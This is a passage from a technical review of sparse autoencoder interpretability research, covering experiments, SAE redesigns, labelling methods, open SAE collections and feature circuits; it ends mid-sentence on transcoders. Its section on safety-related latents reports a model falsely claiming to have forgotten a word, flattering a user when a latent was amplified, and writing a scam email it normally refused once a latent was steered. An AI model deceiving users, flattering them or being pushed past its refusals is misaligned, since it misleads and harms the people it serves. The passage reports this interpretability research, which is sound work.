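In the SAE the group studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 latents were dead and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of these rare latents had a recognisable meaning, and the group considered them a by-product of training the SAE, not part of the language model.

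### Synthetic data and the first attempts on real models

A low loss doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the features that produced the data. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested this with synthetic activations. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and added up about five at a time, with random strengths, to make each activation. Some features were more common than others. They then compared the true directions $g_i$ with the SAE's dictionary vectors using the mean max cosine similarity:

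$$\frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512} \max_j\; \frac{g_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

This metric finds the dictionary vector closest to each true feature and averages the similarities. A score of 1 means the SAE has found every feature.

The SAE recovered almost all of the features, which slightly surprised the researchers. It worked for values of $\lambda$ from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. With a lower $\lambda$, the reconstructions were still good but the dictionary vectors were wrong, so researchers can't judge whether an SAE has worked from reconstruction error alone. Other researchers reproduced the result in *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* (2023), whose title refers to the company where Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had done the work.

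The true features of a real model are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues looked for signs of success that don't require knowing them. On synthetic data, latents rarely died unless the dictionary was larger than the number of features. Dictionaries of different sizes were also most similar when the smaller one had as many latents as there were features. Neither sign appeared clearly in the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes were often quite dissimilar.

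The researchers very tentatively suggested that the model might have more than 100,000 features, although its residual stream had only 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number, because readers took it too seriously and the SAEs were probably undertrained. The team had also divided the penalty by the size of the dictionary, which made good settings harder to find. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023) gave more promising results, but for an extremely small model.

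### Small Pythia models

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) made the first convincing comparison of SAEs with other methods in September 2023. Sharkey supervised the project. The team trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Their SAEs were simpler than those of Bricken and colleagues, with the encoder and decoder sharing the same weights. Each took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

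"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" measured interpretability with an automated method from OpenAI. GPT-4 received five pieces of text that strongly activated a latent and wrote an explanation of what activates it. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token of ten other pieces, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

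Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 latents per layer of Pythia-70M, along with the individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data varies most, while ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve. The SAE latents scored far higher than all of these in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The individual dimensions were no easier to explain than random directions, as one would expect if the residual stream has no privileged axes.

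The absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was for words beginning with "w". For the one that scored −0.11, GPT-4's explanation was "actions performed by a subject or object", which was too vague to predict anything. Dictionaries with fewer vectors than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so high scores are not evidence that a model has more features than dimensions. The smaller dictionaries did reconstruct the activations less accurately.

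The researchers also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and recorded the latents $\bar f_j$. In the original run, they then changed the residual stream at each position from $x$ to

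$$x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{f}_j - f_j)\, d_j$$

where $F$ is a chosen set of latents. This is activation patching restricted to a few directions. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the SAE needed fewer and smaller changes than PCA to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. On the other hand, SAEs with a stronger penalty could not bring the predictions as close, however many latents the researchers patched, because their reconstructions left out more of the information.

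The reconstructions also lost much information on ordinary text. Replacing the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47 nats per token. When Cunningham and colleagues varied $\lambda$, they saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no point where the SAE suddenly did better. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

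The method worked less well on MLP layers. Its latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but so many died that there were sometimes fewer live latents than neurons.

### The one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*

Anthropic's study appeared in October 2023 and concentrated on an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream on 100 billion tokens. They called it the simplest language model that "we profoundly don't understand". In a model with only one layer, each MLP neuron affects the output almost directly, so they could calculate which tokens a latent makes more likely. If a latent has dictionary vector $d_i$, its effect on the logits is approximately

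$$W_U W_2\, d_i$$

per unit of activation, where $W_2$ is the MLP's output matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The SAE uses none of this information in training. If a latent fires on a kind of text and also makes more text of that kind likely, the agreement is independent evidence that the latent is meaningful.

"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) covers SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, but focuses on one with 4,096. It examines four of that SAE's latents in detail, chosen because a program can easily recognise the text that activates them.

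The latent for Arabic script was specific. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% when the latent's activation was above 5 and only 25% when the latent was barely active. Weak activations therefore often had a cause other than Arabic script, though they also had less effect on the output.

The Arabic latent was less sensitive, meaning it missed some Arabic text. For example, it often failed to fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another latent fired instead. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the latent usually fired only on the second. Its activation correlated at 0.74 with a simple statistical measure of whether the text was Arabic.

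The group tested the latent's causal effect by subtracting its contribution from the MLP activations, which lowered the probabilities the model gave to the Arabic tokens that came next. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the latent at its highest observed value, and the model's continuation changed to match the interpretation.

No single neuron matched this feature. At least 27 neurons had a substantial weight in its dictionary vector, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The group searched the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly and found only one example containing Arabic text, so a researcher who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature.

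The other three latents responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The group also trained a second transformer from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and looked for the most similar latents:

| Latent | Correlation with a simple measure of the text type | Correlation with the best match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
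| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The figure for base64 is low mostly because the measure also counts hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE had a separate latent.

### Ratings of latents and neurons

Four hand-picked latents are weak evidence about the other 4,092, so Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, whereas the group's earlier ratings of neurons had relied mainly on the strongest activations. He scored each part of the range separately, for a total of 412 parts from 162 latents and neurons.

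The median score for latents was 12 out of 14, which meant a confident and specific interpretation that fitted the evidence. The median for neurons was 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't come up with a hypothesis. The difference is very large, but Jermyn was the only rater and had helped to write the paper. He gave up to five points for whether strongly activating tokens fitted the interpretation and up to three for whether the effects on the output did. The remaining points were for confidence and specificity. A latent could therefore get a high score mainly because it was clear what made it fire.

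A larger comparison used Anthropic's model Claude, which wrote an explanation for each latent or neuron and then used the explanation to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were better for latents. In another test, Claude used the explanations to decide whether a latent or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

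As a control, the group shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Claude's median score for predicting activations was higher for this SAE than for the one trained on the real model. Many of the control's latents fired on a single token, such as "file", which made them easy to explain. When the group excluded single-token latents, the real model did better. The control scored no better than chance on output tokens, and it did worse than the real model in Jermyn's ratings. The automated activation score is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports the same problem. The tests of output effects are more informative because a latent can pass them only if the trained model uses its direction sensibly.

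How much of the MLP the latents explained was harder to determine. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstructed activations and $L_0$ its loss with the MLP switched off, the share of the loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

The SAE with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. These percentages are high partly because the baseline is a model with its MLP suddenly switched off, which does unusually badly. The group found that training a new transformer with a small MLP could give similarly high percentages. The SAE percentages also include everything the SAE reconstructs, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

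### The same latents in two models

If an SAE finds real features, SAEs trained on similar models should find many of the same ones. Bricken and colleagues tested this on two transformers with the same design and training data. They matched each latent from the first model with the latent from the second whose activations were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. This is good evidence that the latents are not accidents of one training run, but their similarity could also reflect the shared training data.

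The latents' effects on output matched less well than their activations. The two Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in their effects on logits. In the most extreme case, two latents fired on the same abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* and correctly predicted the full stop after it, yet their effects across the whole vocabulary were negatively correlated. The group attributed this to superposition, which gives each latent small, essentially random effects on thousands of tokens that were already very unlikely. These effects dominate the correlation. When the group counted only effects on the token that came next, the similarity in output largely agreed with the similarity in activations.

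### Latents that act like small state machines

Some latents make certain tokens more likely, and those tokens then activate another latent or the same one again. Bricken and colleagues compared groups of latents linked in this way to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. The simplest example has one state. The base64 latent makes base64 tokens more likely, and these tokens activate it again at the next step.

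Two latents together produce variable names such as `ARRAY_MAX_VALUE`. One fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely, and the other fires on underscores and makes a word in capitals more likely. A similar pair produces Tamil text by alternating between the first and second halves of characters, which the tokenizer usually splits in two. Four latents together can generate simple HTML. In one of the larger dictionaries, a chain of latents reproduces part of a standard legal phrase from software licences, "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which the model had apparently memorised.

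The latents in each group are all in the same layer and affect one another only through the text that the model writes, so the groups aren't circuits in the usual sense. The model learned to predict the next token rather than learning each group as a unit, and patterns in the text link the latents. The simple diagrams come from the smallest dictionary, which has 512 latents. In larger dictionaries, several more specific latents replace each of these, and the diagrams become much more complicated.

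### From one layer to larger models

Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the main results on another one-layer model and found that many of the latents were interpretable. About 92% of the dictionary vectors were spread over more than ten neurons, which supports the claim that SAEs do more than pick out individual interpretable neurons. Nanda found no dead latents, but over half of all the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, and Nanda could not work out what that direction meant.

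A one-layer model is an unusually favourable case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Its MLP feeds almost directly into the logits, which Bricken and colleagues acknowledged makes its features more likely to be directions. It also lets researchers interpret each latent by the tokens it promotes. In a deeper model, most latents affect the output only through later layers, and the study had no method for tracing those effects. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that SAEs can also find interpretable directions in models with several layers, but the SAEs' advantage over other methods had nearly disappeared by the last layer.

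The comparison with neurons may not carry over to larger models either. This model had only 512 neurons to represent everything from Korean to computer code, so they may have been more polysemantic than a larger model's neurons. Researchers still dispute how interpretable neurons are in large models.

Compute was another obstacle. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, trained on a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. Many features in a large model are also rare, so the SAE might need a substantial part of the model's own training data to find them. They thought training the SAE could take more compute than training the model itself.

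## Larger dictionaries and better training (2024–2026)

By the end of 2023, researchers had found interpretable latents in models with up to 410 million parameters. Commercial models were much larger, and nobody knew whether SAEs would work on them at an affordable cost. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported that SAEs could find interpretable latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. In June, a team at OpenAI reported the same for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024). Both dictionaries had millions of latents and were still incomplete.

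### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The best-known latent, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the group gave the model the opening of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation every time. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Its weaker activations were less specific, and some were for other San Francisco landmarks.

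The researchers tested the latent's effect by fixing it at ten times its highest observed activation while the model answered questions, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is better evidence for the interpretation than the activating text alone, because the researchers had settled on the interpretation before trying the latent on unrelated prompts. But that activation is far outside the normal range, so the result is only limited evidence of the latent's usual effect.

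Another latent responds to errors in computer code. It fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers set the latent to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. A third latent responds to functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When this latent was set to five times its maximum, the model treated a multiplication function as addition and gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2.

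Most of these latents were not copies of individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, predicted the activations of 100 random latents better than those of 100 random neurons.

A latent can matter for the model's answer without being among the most active. For example, the model should complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball with "Sacramento". The five latents whose removal most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation, and the California latent 97th. The group admits that this example is somewhat cherry-picked, and some other prompts revealed no interesting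 intermediate steps.

### Latents related to safety

Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents related to harm, mostly by running relevant prompts and checking which latents became active. They found some for security flaws in code, gender bias, flattery, deception, seizing power, scam emails and biological weapons. Adjusting several of these changed the model's behaviour as expected. Setting the flattery latent to five times its maximum made the model lavishly praise a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". With the scam latent set to ten times its maximum, the model wrote a fraudulent email, which it normally refused to do.

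In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. It replied that it had forgotten the word, but a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers raised that latent to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and said it couldn't forget it. Raising a latent for honesty also produced a truthful answer.

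A simpler steering method that doesn't require an SAE subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones and uses the difference as a direction. In most of the group's case studies, this failed to steer the model as intended, even where a latent succeeded. But the group used only the few examples that had helped them find the latent, so the simpler method might have worked as well with a larger labelled dataset.

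The researchers warned against reading much into the existence of these latents. Any broad range of training text includes many stories of betrayal, and a model can represent the concept of lying without itself being deceptive. They said they had shown only that the latents were plausibly useful for safety. Establishing whether any were actually useful would require knowing when they activate and which circuits they belong to. The SAEs' training data also contained no conversations in the format used by the deployed model.

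### How large a dictionary needs to be

Both groups used scaling laws to decide how to allocate their compute. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller training runs, that predicts how the loss changes with size or compute. The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. For the Claude SAEs, the loss fell approximately as a power of compute, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of steps.

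Many of the additional latents were dead, meaning they never fired in 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 12 million live latents out of 34 million.

Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents. At the start of training, they set each latent's encoder row to match its dictionary vector. They also added a loss term that used dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which gave the dead latents a training signal that could revive them. Up to 90% of latents died in the group's tests without such measures, but only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents that they trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, taken from five-sixths of the way through the model.

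Even the largest Claude dictionary was far from complete. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it occurred in the training text. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The SAE can still represent a concept that lacks its own latent by combining others. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

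Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They estimated that finding all of them in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model itself. The same concern had come up in 2023, and training SAEs on a commercial model did not resolve it.

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error on GPT-4, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, it is

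$$\begin{aligned} L(n,k) = {}& e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} \\ &+ e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k} \end{aligned}$$

For $k = 32$, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 with 1 million latents and 0.30 with 16 million. The last term doesn't depend on the number of latents $n$, so no dictionary could get below about 0.20 at this sparsity. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of this remaining error could be unstructured noise or structure that SAEs can't represent. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

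### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The Claude SAEs used the same kind of L1 penalty as those of 2023, and Templeton and colleagues believed that the resulting shrinkage significantly harmed them. It appears even with a single latent. Suppose that the correct activation is 1 and the latent's value is $z$. The loss is

$$(1-z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Its derivative is $-2(1-z) + \lambda$, which is zero at

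$$z = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

When the correct value is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the best value is therefore 0.5, even though a perfect reconstruction is possible. For a correct value of $a$, the best value is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The penalty lowers every active latent by the same amount, however strong.

This happens because L1 penalizes the size of a latent's activation, while researchers want to limit L0, the number of active latents. They can't simply add L0 to the loss, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, which gives no gradient to train on. Several SAE redesigns get around this problem.

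### Five redesigns

In a Gated SAE, one calculation decides which latents are active and another decides how strong they are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the encoder with

$$\begin{aligned} \pi &= W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_d)+b_{\text{gate}}\\ f &= \mathbb{1}[\pi > 0]\odot \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_d)+b_{\text{mag}}\bigr) \end{aligned}$$

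where $\mathbb{1}[\pi>0]$ is 1 for each latent with a positive gate value and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a rescaled row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, so the design needs few extra parameters. The loss is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert x-\hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi))\rVert^2$$

The penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer shrinks the strengths. The last term trains the gate to pick useful latents by requiring its values to reconstruct $x$ through a copy of the decoder that this term doesn't update.

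In models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction. Human raters, who did not know which kind of SAE a latent came from, found latents from both kinds about equally interpretable. When the researchers corrected shrinkage in a trained ordinary SAE by adjusting only the strengths of its latents, they gained just a small part of the improvement. The L1 penalty therefore seems to make an SAE learn worse directions as well as strengths that are too small.

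Gao and colleagues removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE, based on a 2013 design by Makhzani and Frey, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_e(x-b_d)\bigr), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

TopK SAEs let researchers choose L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. To check for shrinkage, the group kept the set of active latents fixed and looked for activation values that improved the reconstruction. The best values tended to be higher than the SAE's own values in ordinary SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. The disadvantage of TopK is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, regardless of how much there is to represent.

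The JumpReLU SAE allows the number to vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a learned threshold $\theta$ and penalised L0 itself:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

Suppose a latent has an input of 2.0 when its feature is present and 0.3 from interference when it isn't. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 and a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both remove the interference, but the ReLU also reduces 2.0 to 1.5, while the JumpReLU leaves it unchanged. Since neither the threshold nor L0 has a useful gradient, training approximates the gradients with a straight-through estimator. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

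A fixed $\lambda$ still controls L0 only indirectly. For later SAEs, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) replaced the penalty with one proportional to $(\lVert f\rVert_0 - L_0^\star)^2$, which pulls the number of active latents towards a target $L_0^\star$. It also added a penalty for latents that fire too often, which could eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

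*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead relaxes the TopK rule. In a batch of $B$ tokens, it keeps the $Bk$ largest values overall:

$$f_j^{(b)} = \begin{cases} a_j^{(b)} & \text{if } a_j^{(b)} \text{ is among the } Bk \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a_j^{(b)}$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $b$ before selection. For example, let $k = 2$ and suppose that one token has the values 5, 4 and 3 and another has 2, 0.5 and 0.2. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for one token and 2 and 0.5 for the other. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4, 3 and 2, so it drops a weak value in favour of a strong one. After training, as Barez and colleagues explain, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that a token's latents don't depend on the other texts in the batch. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU are mixed, according to Lamsiyah, Danilov and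 colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job. For example, a latent for punctuation may stop firing on commas once the dictionary has a latent for commas. This saves one active latent but leaves the punctuation latent with an unexplained gap. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counters this by adding up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

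$$\sum_{m \in M}\Bigl\lVert x - b_d - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

For each size $m$ in the set $M$, only the first $m$ latents are used to reconstruct the activation. The early latents must therefore work without the later, more specific ones, so a punctuation latent near the start still has to cover commas. In a toy model with known features, this prevented absorption that occurred in an ordinary SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that it reduces absorption in real models but doesn't eliminate it.

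### Judging and labelling latents

Better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has a latent for every possible activation, so it reconstructs everything perfectly with $k = 1$ but explains nothing. They therefore tested dictionaries in other ways.

One test measured how well the best single latent did on each of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment. Another removed one latent at a time from an SAE on GPT-2 small and measured how widely the effect spread over the model's later predictions. Removing a latent had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the logits, compared with 60% for removing one dimension of the residual stream. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests. More active latents per token also helped, up to a point, but made the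 latents harder to explain by simple text patterns. The group conceded that many activations in the GPT-4 dictionary were still not adequately monosemantic.

Researchers need language models to label millions of latents. Gao and colleagues object that the automated score used by Cunningham and colleagues depends too much on recall, the share of a latent's activations that the explanation covers, and too little on precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. In one case, a latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. Random test passages seldom contain similar text on which the latent doesn't fire, which would expose such an error. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific.

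Researchers also used a check that requires less compute. A program finds the shortest piece of text that still activates a latent, then replaces the words that don't matter with wildcards. Researchers can test the resulting pattern for both precision and recall without running a language model on every example, but such patterns can describe only simple latents.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to grade how well passages that activated a latent matched its label, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for an exact match. For the four latents examined this way, the passages with the strongest activations all matched well. These grades test whether the concept is present when the latent fires, but the group had no rigorous way to measure whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present.

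McDougall and colleagues scored labels with a classification task that can reveal both kinds of error. A language model writes a label after seeing texts that activate the latent and texts that don't. It then uses the label to identify which texts in a shuffled set activate the latent. In their tests, latents that fired rarely tended to score slightly better. The task's difficulty depends on the texts that don't activate the latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend including some that closely resemble the concept, and checking that the label doesn't fit other latents equally well.

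### What reconstruction leaves out

Even a well-labelled dictionary omits part of the original activation. Researchers usually measure how much this matters by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and recording the rise in loss. Bricken and colleagues had reported the percentage of loss recovered for an MLP layer, but this is a very lenient standard for the residual stream because its baseline sets the stream to zero, which erases everything the model has computed up to that layer.

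By this measure, the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues preferred to express the loss in terms of training compute. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model that would take about 10% of GPT-4's compute to train.

The two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, and erasing its residual stream raises the loss to 12. If the SAE fails to recover 1.8% of that difference, the loss is 0.18 nats higher than the intact model's, which could be as much as a model gains from ten times more training compute. The compute figure is more informative because it compares the SAE with a working language model instead of a broken one. It doesn't mean that the SAE captured only 10% of GPT-4's features, or that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted has the same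 abilities as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A small reconstruction error can also cause a large rise in loss if it affects something that later layers depend on. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even though they left a similar share of the variance unexplained. They therefore fine-tuned some of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. To do this, they added a loss term, the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ with and without the SAE.

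### Open collections

Training good SAEs is expensive, so much later research has relied on public collections. Gemma Scope, which Google released in 2024, covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (*Making LLMs Explainable*). Llama Scope, also from 2024, covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents each. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with up to a million latents. The collection includes transcoders and versions of everything for the chat models.

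Alibaba released Qwen-Scope on April 30, 2026, according to AI Beat (2026). In a paper that followed in May, Deng, Wang and colleagues describe 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The models have 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, and the SAEs use TopK with 50 or 100 active latents, according to the online summary *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*.

Enthusiasm for redesigning SAEs has waned even as new collections have been released. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues wrote that they had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They were more interested in using SAEs to debug strange model behaviour and trace large circuits.

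## From features to circuits (2024–2026)

A list of active features doesn't explain how a model arrives at an answer. Suppose a Texas feature is active when a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with the Texas feature playing no part. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that telling these apart requires knowing which features activate which. From 2024 on, researchers developed several ways to trace these connections.

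### Circuits of SAE features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. Each activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, and the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Both latents and errors can be part of a circuit. Nobody can interpret the errors, but including them keeps the model's computation intact.

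The next step is to measure how much each latent matters. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", the measure $m$ could be the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". Patching every latent separately would take too long, so the group estimated the effects from gradients:

$$\text{effect of latent } i \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\bigl(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\bigr)$$

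This gives an estimate for every latent from two forward runs and one backward run. The estimates were inaccurate in the earliest layers, so the group used a slower version that combines gradients from ten points between the two values. They estimated the effects of connections similarly and kept only the latents and connections with large effects.

On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit built from neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAEs' advantage, because an error node counts as one node but can contain a great deal of information. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits that people can read are also less complete. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the group annotated a circuit of 86 nodes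 that accounted for only 21% of performance. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular, and others carry this information past the end of the clause.

The group's best evidence that such circuits are useful comes from a classifier with an unwanted cue. They trained it, on top of Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. The circuit behind its answers had 67 features. The researchers inspected each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

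| | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50% for gender means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender. Removing features worked much better than removing neurons, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose the neurons but not the features. The method doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted cue in advance, but in this experiment the researchers had planted the cue themselves, which probably made the relevant features easier to recognise.

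### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations before and after an MLP layer, but not the computation in between. Researchers can measure how one feature affects another through the MLP on a particular prompt, but the result depends on which neurons are active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature activates a later one on one prompt, but not whether it does so on others, or whether English surnames would have the same effect.

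A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

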